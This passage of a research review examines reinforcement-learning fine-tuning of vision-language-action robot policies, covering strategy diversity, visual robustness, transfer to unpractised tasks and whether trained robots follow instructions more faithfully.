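They also gave π0 up to 256 attempts from each of 32 starting situations. After reinforcement learning, the policy needed far fewer attempts to succeed at least once, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts grew. Much of the improvement came from making the policy reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

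DRIVE encourages this variety directly. The robot makes eight attempts from the same starting situation, and the method compares the sequences of internal representations that the VLA produced during each one. The comparison allows for differences in speed, so doing the same thing more slowly doesn't count as a new approach. Each attempt gets a score of 1 minus its average similarity to the other seven. DRIVE then sets the scores of failed attempts to 0 and rescales those of successful attempts so that the most typical gets 0 and the most unusual gets 1.

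Suppose three attempts succeed, with average similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Their scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which become 0, 0.33 and 1 after rescaling. If the bonus has a weight of 0.1, the three attempts receive bonuses of 0, 0.033 and 0.1 at the end, before discounting. A version that also rewarded unusual failures reached a lower success rate later in training than the version that limited the bonus to successes.

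Li, Liu and colleagues present the bonus as potential-based shaping, but the potential isn't always zero at the end of an attempt, so the bonus can change which policy is best. If a success earns 1, an unusual method that works 95% of the time can average up to 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045, which is more than a typical method earns by always working. The bonus shrinks as the unusual method becomes common, so the effect is probably small.

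In new conditions, DRIVE beat ordinary PPO by 5.3 points with π0 and 2.0 points with π0.5. Much of π0's gain came from the two RoboTwin tasks, where it was 9.3 points, compared with 2.0 on LIBERO-Plus. With π0.5, a much simpler change, raising PPO's upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, did almost as well, averaging 72.6% in new conditions compared with 73.1% for DRIVE.

The researchers also trained policies in a simulated copy of a real two-armed robot, then ran them on the real one. When they added objects or changed the tabletop or lighting, the policy trained with ordinary PPO succeeded in 77 of 120 trials and the DRIVE policy in 88. Two equally good policies would differ by at least this much by chance in about one comparison in eight. The test didn't include the policy from before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning made the real robot more robust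 than imitation alone.

Ma and colleagues use the target shares described earlier to preserve several strategies without measuring how similar those strategies are. They trained π0 and π0.5 with this method, Uni-TMPO, in three scenes of the CALVIN benchmark and tested them in a fourth. The table shows how often the robot completed five tasks in a row. In the last two columns, the robot practised in the test scene.

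| Model | Before | Ordinary RL, other scenes | Uni-TMPO, other scenes | Ordinary RL, test scene | Uni-TMPO, test scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 57.5% | 55.3% | 61.9% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| π0.5 | 61.3% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 87.0% | 89.2% |

With π0.5, ordinary reinforcement learning gained 17.8 points from practice in other scenes and 25.7 from practice in the test scene. So practice in other scenes gave about 69% of the gain from practice in the test scene, close to the share in the DRIVE study. With π0, practice in other scenes didn't help. The 2.2-point drop is small enough to be chance, even over 1,000 test sequences. Uni-TMPO did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in both cases, and on five MetaWorld tasks that the robot hadn't practised.

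A simpler experiment shows why a second strategy can matter. A simulated robot could reach its target by going left or right around a wall, and the shorter left route earned slightly more reward. After ordinary reinforcement learning, 95% of successful attempts went left, compared with 55% after Uni-TMPO. With the left route blocked, only the Uni-TMPO policy reached the target. The researchers report the same behaviour on a real robot that could place a block on either of two targets, but they give only example attempts and no success rates.

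These results seem to conflict with the finding that successful attempts become more varied under ordinary PPO. The rewards may explain the difference. In the wall experiment, the left route earned a higher reward, so training pushed the policy to abandon the right one. A reward that treats all successes alike doesn't create that pressure, but it doesn't prevent the policy from losing a route either.

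### Teaching the policy what to ignore

Liu and colleagues suspect that neither imitation nor PPO makes a policy robust to visual changes beyond those in its training. Training on more varied scenes is one remedy, but a success signal doesn't separate changes that should affect how the arm moves, such as a carrot in a different place, from those that shouldn't, such as a new tablecloth.

Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, add this information to PPO. For each image from practice, their method PAIR-VLA creates two altered versions. One has a different background and no distracting objects, so the right action stays the same. In the other, the target object has moved or turned. The training loss is

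L = L_PPO + a·D(original, new background) − b·min(c, D(original, moved object)),

where D is the KL divergence between the policy's action distributions for the two images, and a and b are weights. The first added term penalizes the policy for reacting to the background. The second rewards it for reacting to the moved object, up to a limit c that keeps this term from taking over.

On ManiSkill3, PAIR-VLA beat ordinary PPO in new visual conditions by an average of 16.6 points with π0.5 and 9.1 with OpenVLA. Some test conditions resembled the altered images used in training, but the policies also improved under new lighting, which was not one of the alterations. The method doesn't change how the finished policy runs, but training requires identifying the target's pixels and redrawing the scene with the target moved. A simulator does both easily. On a real robot, a segmentation model could find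 the target, but moving it in the image would be harder.

An approach that needs fewer resources is to distort the training images. Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) found in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* that this works only if the distorted images go to the critic but not the policy. They trained π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 with PPO on LIBERO-Spatial, then tested them on five kinds of visual change from LIBERO-Plus. The two distortions were overlay, which blends each camera image with an unrelated photograph, and shift, which moves the image by up to 10 pixels.

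| Training | π0.5, familiar | π0.5, new | GR00T N1.5, familiar | GR00T N1.5, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 78.8% | 56.7% | 42.0% | 27.0% |
| PPO, clean images | 93.2% | 73.9% | 95.4% | 66.0% |
| PPO, overlay for policy and critic | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| PPO, overlay for critic only | 98.0% | 81.7% | 97.4% | 66.0% |
| PPO, shift for critic only | 95.8% | 78.9% | 96.4% | 76.0% |

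Distorting the input images during PPO updates destroyed the policy. The robot had chosen its actions from clean images, so PPO compared the probability of each action given a distorted image with its earlier probability given a clean one. Grooten and Vanschoren found that PPO then clipped too many updates.

The critic helps the policy indirectly, because the vision-language model stays frozen and the policy never learns from a distorted image. A critic that gives similar values to clean and distorted views may produce more reliable advantages for the policy to learn from. Each model gained most from the distortion that resembled its main weakness. Overlay raised π0.5's success with noisy images from 40.7% to 67.8%, and shift raised GR00T's success with new camera angles from 39.4% to 58.8%. Combining the two distortions worked less well than using the better one alone.

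Each result comes from a single training run. For π0.5, training with overlays beat training on clean images at all five overlay strengths, by 2.7 to 7.8 points. But all five comparisons use the same clean-image run, so if that run scored low by chance, every overlay strength would look better than it is.

In this study, PPO on clean images already improved success under visual change by 17.2 points for π0.5 and 39.0 for GR00T. Both gains are measured against the policy's own starting checkpoint, which was weak even in familiar conditions. So although they look better than the vision results for OpenVLA, a fully trained imitation policy might do as well. An earlier figure for π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus was 85.7%, although it covers more suites and more kinds of change.

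### Using demonstrations to shorten practice

PPO needs a lot of practice to gain its advantage in new conditions. Poyarkov and colleagues tried to reduce the amount by using demonstrations during reinforcement learning as well as before it. One version adds the ordinary imitation loss to PPO's. The other penalizes the KL divergence from the imitation policy, measured in the situations the robot reaches while practising. Both apply the extra term at full strength for the first 100,000 steps and phase it out by step 300,000. The table gives OpenVLA's success rates on the tests from Liu and colleagues.

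| Training | Practice steps | Familiar | Vision | Semantics | Execution | All new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0 | 82% | 74% | 60% | 46% | 62% |
| PPO | 1 million | 75% | 65% | 62% | 67% | 64% |
| PPO, starting from the imitation policy | 1 million | 87% | 78% | 69% | 51% | 69% |
| PPO with imitation loss | 1 million | 91% | 74% | 73% | 74% | 74% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 1 million | 93% | 76% | 76% | 79% | 77% |
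| PPO | 2 million | 92% | 76% | 75% | 82% | 77% |

Training with the KL penalty matched the full PPO run with half the practice. Starting PPO from the imitation policy was less effective. That policy inherited the planner's weakness in execution and gained only 5 points there in a million steps, while PPO without this start reached 67%. This fits the idea that the planner's narrow paths limit what the robot learns. But learning from the planner isn't harmful in itself, since training with the KL penalty used the same imitation policy as its reference and still reached 79%. The penalty may work better because it guides the robot in situations the robot has reached by itself and is then removed.

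The penalty's strength made a large difference. At half the best setting, average success in new conditions was 63%, about the same as for PPO with no penalty. At a sixth of the best setting, it was 52%, worse than with no penalty. It's unclear why a weak penalty would lower success, and part of the difference may be chance, since some settings had only one training run.

Demonstrations can also keep PPO from failing outright. In *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025), ordinary PPO collapsed on about half of the MetaWorld tasks tested. Adding an imitation loss, starting with ten demonstrations, raised average success to 93%, compared with 70% for supervised fine-tuning on ten demonstrations and 89% on 100.

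## Does practising some tasks improve tasks the robot never practised?

Practising picking up boxes and cups may make a robot better or worse at picking up knives. Practice changes weights that the model uses for every task, so an update that helps with boxes can damage a skill that nobody was testing, a problem researchers call forgetting. In the OpenVLA study by Liu and colleagues, PPO beat imitation by 26 points with new objects. But every policy had trained with the same 16 objects, so the study couldn't show how much variety the practice needs.

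In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) varied the number of practised tasks from 1 to 144. They started from π0.5 and worked entirely in simulation, on the MolmoSpaces benchmark. In every task the robot had to grasp and lift an object in a household scene, so a new task had a new object or scene but never a new goal or kind of movement, such as pouring.

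### From 1 task to 144

The larger training sets combined equal numbers of objects and scenes, from two objects in two scenes (4 tasks) to twelve objects in twelve scenes (144 tasks). Each set contained all the smaller ones, and π0.5 started with a success rate of about 30% on each, so no set was much easier than another. For the one-task condition, the researchers trained a separate policy on each of four tasks, two with a box and two with a spatula.

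In each round of training, the robot attempted every task 20 times, and the researchers then updated the model or its critic. Most runs had 10 rounds. The two methods that use a critic were still improving after 10 rounds on the 144 tasks, so the researchers ran them for 15 rounds, or 43,200 attempts each.

The researchers then tested each policy on the tasks it had practised, on eight new scenes for each practised object, and on six objects that appeared in none of the training sets: an atomizer, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a remote control and a wine bottle. They tried each new object in eight scenes, with 32 attempts per scene, and repeated the training three times. The 1,536 attempts per trained policy measure success on these six objects well, but six objects are a small sample of what a robot might have to pick up.

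### Three ways to learn from the attempts

In the simplest method, which the researchers call filtered supervised fine-tuning, they discarded the failed attempts and trained the whole model to imitate the successful ones.

Best-of-N selection leaves π0.5 unchanged and trains a critic, a small separate network. The critic estimates Q(o, a), the value of an action chunk in a given situation, rather than V(o), the value of the situation alone, which PPO's critic usually estimates. As in RECAP, each step before success gives a reward of −1, so a higher score means a faster predicted success. At each decision, π0.5 generates 32 chunks from different random noise, and the robot executes the first five actions of the highest-scoring chunk before choosing again.

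Suppose the robot is reaching for a knife and four of the proposed chunks score −40, −44, −52 and −64. Best-of-N picks the first, but it can't do better than the best proposal. If one proposed chunk in ten leads to a good grasp, a set of 32 has a 97% chance of containing at least one good chunk. If only one in a hundred does, the chance falls to 27%.

Off-policy generative policy optimization (OGPO; Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2026) uses such a critic to change the policy. Sampling another chunk from the policy takes only computation, whereas an attempt takes time on a robot. OGPO therefore samples a group of chunks for a recorded situation and scores them all with the critic, without the robot executing any. The advantage of a chunk is its score minus the group's average. In the knife example, the average is −50, so the four advantages are +10, +6, −2 and −14. An update like PPO's then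 makes the first two chunks more probable and the last two less probable. To calculate the probability ratios, OGPO adds noise to the steps of the flow, as *π_RL* does.

This resembles GRPO, but the group consists of alternative actions in one situation instead of whole attempts. If the critic is accurate, a later drop no longer counts against a good reach. The critic can also keep learning from old attempts, which ordinary PPO must discard. The main risk is that the critic overrates a bad chunk of actions and the policy learns to produce it. Patil and colleagues reduce this risk in several ways, including an extra loss that trains the policy to imitate successful attempts.

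| | Copying successes | Best-of-N | OGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of π0.5 that changes | The whole model | None | The action expert |
| Attempts used | Successes | All | All, with extra weight on successes |
| Role of the critic during practice | None | Picks one of 32 chunks | Picks one of 32 chunks and trains the policy |
| Role of the critic in the final test | None | Picks one of 32 chunks | None |

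### Forgetting gives way to transfer

All three methods improved the practised tasks. OGPO outperformed copying by 53 points when the robot practised one task and by 43 to 50 points when it practised several. Best-of-N outperformed copying by 26 points with one task and by 15 to 21 points with several.

The number of tasks mattered much more for objects and scenes that the robot hadn't practised. After practice on a single task, success with new objects fell below that of the original π0.5, and success in new scenes improved modestly at best. As the number of tasks grew, both critic-based methods stopped causing forgetting and began to improve success. The largest gains were 58 points in new scenes and 39 points with new objects, which raised success from about 30% on both tests to roughly 88% and 68%. OGPO did significantly better than best-of-N.

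Training the model to copy successful attempts transferred much less. After practice on 64 tasks, its success rate with new objects was 10.6 points below the original model's, partly because the researchers retrained the whole model. When they trained only the action expert, success with new objects fell by just 2.2 points, but the policy improved only marginally on the practised tasks and in new scenes.

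OGPO trained only the action expert and left the vision-language model unchanged, but this restriction alone does not seem to explain its lead. Copying with the same restriction gained very little, so the restriction can prevent some forgetting without producing the transfer.

### More objects or more scenes?

In the main experiment, the numbers of objects and scenes grew together. To separate their effects, Korniak and colleagues trained some policies on one object, a box, in up to 16 scenes, and others on up to eight objects in one scene each. They tested every policy on the box in eight new scenes and on eight new objects.

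Practising with varied scenes or objects helped most when the test changed the same thing. With best-of-N and eight tasks, practising eight scenes gave 6.6 points more in new scenes than practising eight objects did, but 9.4 points less with new objects.

Overall, varying the objects helped more than varying the scenes. With OGPO, practising with more objects eventually raised success above the original model's on both tests. Practising in more scenes barely raised it above that level for new objects, even with all 16 scenes. The researchers suggest that a new object often requires a different grasp, whereas a new scene mainly changes the camera image.

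Best-of-N did better than the original π0.5 on new objects only after practice with eight objects. It did worse after practice with one or four, so a developer who tested transfer after four objects would have concluded that the method doesn't work.

### Which new objects benefited?

The gains were largest where the new object resembled a practised one. In one test, policies practised with either a box or a spatula and then tried to pick up a knife. With best-of-N and OGPO, but not with copying, practice on the spatula, which needs a similar grasp, helped more than practice on the box.

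The main experiment gave similar evidence. OGPO's success with forks and knives rose substantially between the one-task and four-task conditions, and every policy from the four-task condition onwards had practised with spatulas. Success with forks and knives levelled off at 64 tasks, and the researchers suspect that the objects added after that were too different to help. They included soap dispensers and salt and pepper shakers, which are shaped more like bottles. After they were added, Best-of-N's success rose from 29% to 42% with the atomizer and from 24% to 44% with the wine bottle.

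The wine bottle is also the clearest exception to OGPO's lead. OGPO rose from 42% to 58% with the atomizer but only from 9% to 12% with the wine bottle, far below the original π0.5. Copying also fell well below the original model. Changing the policy can therefore erase a skill that practice doesn't exercise, even when the average over new objects rises, so an average gain of 39 points doesn't rule out forgetting on a particular object. Best-of-N can still choose badly, but π0.5 can still generate its original grasps.

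### Why might a critic transfer when copying doesn't?

Best-of-N provides the strongest evidence that the critic matters. Nothing else changes, so any improvement with a new object must come from how the critic ranks π0.5's own proposals.

One possible reason is that the rules for judging a grasp vary less between objects than the movements do. For example, a gripper that closes too high misses both a spatula and a knife. The critic also receives π0.5's internal representation of the images and the instruction, so it doesn't have to learn visual features from scratch. If that representation is similar for spatulas and knives, what the critic learns about one can apply to the other.

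Failed attempts probably help too. Copying only the successful attempts discards about 70% of π0.5's first attempts, but the critic can learn from the failures, for example that a grasp one centimetre higher misses the handle.

The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Training a critic on successes alone would show how much the failures contribute. Korniak and colleagues also didn't test PPO, whose critic scores situations rather than individual actions, so their results don't show that learning an action critic is necessary for this transfer.

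### What makes a good critic?

The researchers compared several critic designs using best-of-N. They measured success on practised tasks, so the results show which critics learn well but not which transfer best.

Adding residual connections, which let information skip layers of the network, raised success by more than 10 points over a plain network. The training target also mattered. A Monte Carlo target is the return the robot actually got in the rest of the attempt. A temporal-difference target adds the reward over the next few steps to the critic's estimate of the return after them, so a good grasp can keep a high target even if the robot later drops the object. Temporal-difference targets with an ordinary squared-error loss gave the largest and most consistent gains.

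Distributional critics, which predict a probability for each range of returns as RECAP's does, scaled poorly to many tasks. The researchers suspect this is because returns are distributed very differently from task to task. RECAP may reduce this problem by rescaling the returns for each task.

To test whether training on many tasks helps a critic learn new ones faster, the researchers took a critic trained on 64 tasks and continued training it on new scenes and objects. In the first round, it gave a much higher success rate than a critic that started from random weights. The gap closed by the next round, and after that the pretrained critic fell behind. The earlier training helped immediately but didn't speed up later learning, possibly because long training makes a network harder to change.

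Selecting among 32 chunks also slows the robot down. On the researchers' hardware, one decision took 511 milliseconds, compared with 146 for a single chunk. Selecting among eight chunks took 233 milliseconds and worked almost as well, so the researchers recommend eight for a real robot. OGPO avoids the delay because the finished policy acts without the critic.

### When the tasks have less in common

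Picking up a knife and picking up a spatula are closely related tasks. Korniak and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on LIBERO, where tasks can differ in objects, movements and goals. The robot practised up to 64 tasks and then attempted 25 others. Neither copying nor best-of-N improved the unpractised tasks. Copying caused substantial forgetting and best-of-N caused very little, so the critic's only advantage on LIBERO was less forgetting. With 64 practised tasks, best-of-N barely improved on the original model even on those tasks. The researchers didn't run OGPO in this test.

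In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT with GRPO and got more encouraging results on LIBERO. The model practised nine of the ten tasks in a suite while the tenth was held out, and they repeated this with three different held-out tasks in each of three suites. For comparison, they trained the same starting model to imitate 450 demonstrations of the nine tasks. Both methods reached more than 90% success on the tasks they trained on. The table shows Li and colleagues' results on the held-out tasks.

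| Suite | More imitation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | All three tasks fell to 0% | All three improved, by 5 to 15 points |
| LIBERO-Object | One rose from 57.8% to 74.6%; the other two got worse | All three improved, one of them by 36.5 points |
| LIBERO-Spatial | One fell by 10 points; the other two failed completely | Gains of 28.5, 7.1 and 13.3 points |

Imitation improved performance on only one held-out task, picking up a carton of milk, where its gain of 16.8 points was almost the same as GRPO's 16.4. GRPO did better on all the other held-out tasks.

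The held-out tasks weren't entirely new, however. The original OpenVLA-OFT never succeeded on LIBERO, so the researchers first gave it one demonstration per task, apparently including the tasks they later held out. The experiment therefore shows whether practice on other tasks strengthens or erases a weakly learned skill, not whether the robot can acquire a skill it has never seen. The tasks within a suite are also more alike than the LIBERO tasks that Korniak and colleagues used. For example, every LIBERO-Object task is to put a grocery item in a basket.

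Forgetting after imitation can be just as severe on other benchmarks. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), a policy succeeded 90.8% of the time on ten simulated two-armed tasks. The researchers then trained it to imitate demonstrations of two new block-stacking tasks. It reached 93% success on the new tasks, but its success on the original ten fell to 16.6%, and it failed completely on six of them. Adding the policy's own earlier attempts at the old tasks to the training data reduced the forgetting. In a harder version of the test, with the main camera pointed straight down, success on the old tasks was 36.0% with these attempts and 21.4% without them.

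Training a model on its own attempts may cause less forgetting because they already resemble what the model does, so learning from them requires smaller changes. *Towards Long-Lived Robots* cites evidence for this from language models trained with reinforcement learning on their current attempts. But the copying method in the MolmoSpaces experiment also used the robot's own attempts, some of them from earlier rounds, and it still caused forgetting. Using the robot's own data evidently isn't enough to prevent forgetting when training changes the whole model and ignores failures.

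### Practice in only one environment

*Qwen-VLA* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen language models, tested transfer across whole benchmarks. It trained one VLA to control several kinds of robot, first by imitation and then with PPO. PPO ran only in SimplerEnv, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The table gives success rates before the last round of imitation, after it, and after PPO. The model never trained on DOMINO, a benchmark with moving objects. SimplerEnv-OOD has new goals, such as putting a carrot next to a plate instead of on it.

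| Benchmark | Before | After imitation | After PPO | Change from PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv (practised) | 64.3% | 70.8% | 73.7% | +2.9 |
| SimplerEnv-OOD | 25.3% | 31.6% | 32.0% | +0.4 |
| DOMINO | 21.1% | 25.7% | 26.6% | +0.9 |
| RoboCasa | 40.4% | 56.0% | 56.7% | +0.7 |
| RoboTwin, easy | 64.3% | 86.3% | 86.1% | −0.2 |
| RoboTwin, hard | 66.4% | 87.1% | 87.2% | +0.1 |
| LIBERO | 90.8% | 97.8% | 97.9% | +0.1 |

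The Qwen team describes this as mild positive transfer. The results are good evidence that PPO in one simulator caused little forgetting in the others, but weak evidence that it improved performance there. An 80% chance of detecting a 0.9-point difference would take about 37,000 attempts with each policy. The 0.4-point gain on SimplerEnv-OOD is also notable because that test changes the goals but keeps the same robot and simulator. Imitation on a varied set of tasks had raised the same score by 6.3 points.

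PPO improved Qwen-VLA by only 2.9 points even in the environment where the robot practised, so there was little improvement to transfer. The MolmoSpaces policies started at about 30% and had far more room to improve. The contrast fits the finding that practice needs variety before other tasks benefit, but it doesn't prove that narrow practice caused Qwen-VLA's small gains, because the two studies also differ in their models, methods and tests.

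### Tests on real robots

There is much less evidence from real robots. The MolmoSpaces results come only from simulation, and the real-robot test in *SimpleVLA-RL* covered tasks that the policy had practised in simulation.

GRAPE and Evo-RL both raised success with unfamiliar objects on real robots. In Evo-RL, the robot practised only wiping a table, so practising one task doesn't always make a robot worse with new objects, at least when the movement stays the same. Both tests are small, and neither varied the number of practised tasks, so they can't confirm the pattern from simulation.

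If practice on other tasks doesn't help enough, the robot has to practise the new task, and there are efficient ways to do that. In *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning*, Bhatia, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) let a robot learn which instructions to give its own VLA. A vision-language model generates a few short commands from the camera image, and a critic learns from practice which command makes progress in each situation.

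For example, a model based on π0.5 failed when told to "put the hammer on the plate and pick up the mushroom", partly because it confused the hammer with other objects. But it responded correctly to "move down and grasp" when the gripper was in the right place. With this method, a real robot arm adapted to four long tasks of this kind in fewer than 100 attempts. The method only recombines movements the VLA can already make, and four of ten long LIBERO tasks remained unsolved.

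## Do the trained robots follow instructions more faithfully?

A robot told to put the carrot on the plate may do so because it uses the instruction or because the carrot is the only object on the table, and the attempt counts as a success either way. Instruction adherence means doing what the instruction says even when the scene suggests a different action, so a success rate measures it only in scenes where the robot could do a different task.

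### When does a success reward teach a robot to listen?

Suppose a carrot and an eggplant lie on the table, and a policy puts the carrot on the plate whatever the instruction. If every training instruction asks for the carrot, this policy gets full reward, and using the instruction can't improve on that. If one in ten asks for the eggplant, the policy still gets 90% of the reward, so it has little to gain from using the instruction. If half ask for the eggplant, it gets only half the reward.

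Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a limit on how much the actions can depend on the instruction once the scene is known:

I(instruction; action | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene).

The left side is the information that the instruction and the action share. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is to an observer who sees only the scene. This uncertainty is 0 bits if the scene always comes with the same instruction, 0.47 bits if two instructions occur in a nine-to-one ratio, and 1 bit if they are equally common.

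When instructions are split evenly between the carrot and the eggplant, following them earns more reward than always taking the same object, but the robot has to try both objects to learn this. If it always takes the carrot, the eight attempts in each GRPO group either all succeed or all fail, which provides no training signal. If it takes the eggplant 10% of the time by chance, 57% of the "eggplant" groups contain at least one success to learn from.

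### How much do VLAs rely on the scene?

Lian and colleagues trained the same VLA with and without instructions. On 24 RoboCasa tasks, the version with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time and the version without them 44.6%. On the three LIBERO suites where the scene reveals the task, the version without instructions scored between 86.0% and 99.6%. On LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share a single scene, it scored 9.8%, compared with 97.4% for the version with instructions. A policy that picked one of the ten tasks at random and performed it perfectly would score 10%.

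Many benchmark tasks don't require language, but a model trained with instructions might still use the instructions. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave normally trained models an empty instruction. LIBERO success fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5 and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. The larger drop for π0 may mean that it relies more on language, or only that an unfamiliar empty prompt disrupts it more.

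The researchers also wrote counterfactual instructions, which specify a different but feasible task in a familiar scene. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 such tasks, some with objects that the models hadn't seen during fine-tuning. The table shows how often the robot touched the relevant object and how often it finished the task. It could touch both objects in one attempt.

| Model | Requested object touched | Requested task done | Original object touched | Original task done |
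|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

The models mostly did the task they had trained on instead of the requested one. In one suite, removing the original object from the scene raised average success at the requested task from 20% to 40%. So the original object caused many of the failures, although the models also lacked some of the skill they needed.

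Fei and colleagues saw the same behavior in LIBERO-Plus, where a robot told to pick up the butter still picked up the alphabet soup.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction, substituting another visible object, an arbitrary noun or an unrelated sentence. When the instruction named another visible object, the robots mostly still went for the original. Yet simple classifiers could identify the newly requested object from the models' internal states, so the instruction did reach the model, but its tokens only weakly influenced the actions.

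When π0.5 failed to follow an instruction in one study, it usually did a task from its training instead. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) labeled 381 attempts by π0.5 after changing the instruction or the scene. The robot repeated the original task in 52% of attempts and did another task from its training in 15%. It did what was asked, or nearly so, in 27%. In nine attempts, the researchers swapped two objects and then moved them slightly. Each time, the robot adjusted its reach to the shift but went for the object in the familiar place, not the one in the instruction. The instruction seems to select a familiar movement, which the robot then adjusts using its camera images.

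A robot that follows instructions faithfully should also do nothing when the requested object is missing. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) tests this case on real robots. A robot that practises only feasible tasks is never rewarded for doing nothing, so rewarding task success does not teach it this behaviour.

### What to do and how to do it

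An instruction can also specify how to do a task. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what-level instructions, such as "put the carrot on the plate", from how-level ones, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end".

The experiment tested five VLAs, including π0 and LangForce, on pick-and-place tasks in SimplerEnv. After each failure, a vision-language model watched the video and wrote a correction. The robot then tried again from the same starting state in one of three ways: with the correction, with the correction reversed (for example, "left" instead of "right"), or with no correction but different random noise.

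The three general-purpose VLAs succeeded in 12.8% of attempts with the right correction and 11.8% with the reversed one. For InstructVLA and LangForce, two models designed to follow instructions better, the corresponding rates were 6.8% and 3.4%. None of the five did clearly better with the right correction. Retrying without a correction worked more often, at 28.2% for the first group and 11.2% for the second. This comparison may exaggerate the harm from corrections, because the corrected attempts reused the random seed that had led to the failure.

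Park and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, because one sentence usually describes a whole recording even though the movement keeps changing. They added a sentence about the robot's movement to each segment of 43,771 recordings and retrained the models. They compared the paths the robot took after a correction and after the opposite correction. The paths differed in the requested direction in about 84% of cases for the retrained models and about 53% for models trained on the original sentences, compared with 50% expected by chance.

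Task success didn't rise consistently, and the improvement didn't extend to other kinds of instruction about how to do a task. In one test, an invisible barrier blocked one side of the carrot, and only the instruction indicated which side was open. Every successful attempt passed over the barrier, even with the retrained models. When told which end of the carrot to grasp, those models chose the correct end no more often than chance.

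Ordinary reinforcement learning is unlikely to fix this, because the robot gets the same reward for putting the carrot on the plate whichever end it grasps. The reward would also have to depend on whether the robot did the task in the way requested.

### What does reinforcement learning change?

The OpenVLA study by Liu and colleagues comes closest to testing whether reinforcement learning helps a robot choose what the instruction names. In some of its tests, the robot must choose between two objects or two receptacles. The table compares each of these with a similar test that had only one candidate.

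| What the test adds | Imitation | PPO | Kept by imitation | Kept by PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second known object | 78.1% → 61.5% | 93.8% → 75.0% | 79% | 80% |
| A second new object | 45.3% → 29.7% | 71.4% → 57.8% | 66% | 81% |
| A second receptacle beside the usual plate | 78.1% → 67.2% | 93.8% → 81.2% | 86% | 87% |
| A second new receptacle | 61.5% → 45.8% | 75.0% → 59.9% | 74% | 80% |

If the extra item affected only the robot's choice, not its movements, the share of its success rate that the robot kept after the item was added would show how often it chose correctly. By this measure, PPO was no better than imitation at choosing between known objects or ignoring an extra receptacle, so its higher success in those tests came from carrying out the task better.

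The PPO policy did keep more of its success than the imitation policy with new objects and receptacles, but better handling may explain part of this too. With a second new object added, the imitation policy kept 80% of its successful grasps and the PPO policy kept 86%, a smaller gap than in success on the whole task.

This fits the training conditions. Each training scene held one object and one yellow plate, and every instruction used the same sentence pattern, so PPO never rewarded the robot for choosing between objects or plates. Both policies still did better than random choice, probably because OpenVLA had already learned to connect words with objects.

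PPO's better result with reworded instructions, such as "on the plate, put the carrot", is also ambiguous. There was only one object and one plate, so a policy that ignored the instruction would have succeeded just as often with the new wording. The test shows that unfamiliar wording disturbed the PPO policy less, but not that the policy understood it better.

Other results are mixed. GRAPE's preference training helped more with "left" and "right" than with reworded instructions, and PPO barely improved Qwen-VLA's performance on new goals. In the SimpleVLA-RL study, GRPO improved performance on LIBERO-Goal tasks that the robot had learned weakly and hadn't practised, and the robot needed the instruction to tell those tasks apart. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained their planner with reinforcement learning, which improved results in all seven LIBERO-Plus categories, including wording, by 2.2 to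 7.0 points, but the VLA that carried out the planner's commands stayed frozen.

None of these studies reports how the same VLA responds to swapped, contradictory or empty instructions before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, and few published tests of this kind exist. It is therefore unclear whether the fine-tuning makes a VLA follow instructions more closely or strengthens its tendency to infer the task from the scene instead.

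A simple test would be to remove or change the instruction and compare the robot's behavior before and after training. Suppose training raises success with the normal instruction from 60% to 90%. If success at the same task with an empty instruction also rises, from 40% to 85%, most of the improvement doesn't depend on language. If the robot instead switches objects more often when the instruction changes, it has learned to follow instructions more faithfully.

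### Rewards that depend on the requested object

Luo and colleagues recorded which drawer the robot chose before and after reinforcement learning, although they used small diffusion policies and always asked for the middle drawer. Their figures can be used to distinguish opening more drawers from choosing the right one more often. In the table, "share right" is successes divided by the sum of successes and wrong-drawer failures. The real-robot tests used policies trained in simulation.

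| Reward during practice | Simulation: right / wrong | Share right | Real robot: right / wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% / 14.1% | 55% | 10.8% / 8.3% | 57% |
| Robometer | 27.4% / 25.0% | 52% | 17.5% / 24.2% | 42% |
| Simulator's success signal | 31.1% / 15.7% | 66% | 20.0% / 10.0% | 67% |
| Robometer after putting other objects back | 31.3% / 16.0% | 66% | 18.3% / 10.8% | 63% |

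With Robometer's reward, the robot opened drawers more often but became less likely to choose the right one. It improved at both opening drawers and choosing the right one with the other two rewards, which give no credit for opening the wrong drawer but don't subtract points for it.

An explicit penalty for side effects might improve instruction following more than a success signal, which doesn't measure them. Even with the simulator's success signal, the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer by more than 2 cm rose by 5 percentage points. Some of these attempts counted as successes because they also opened the middle drawer.

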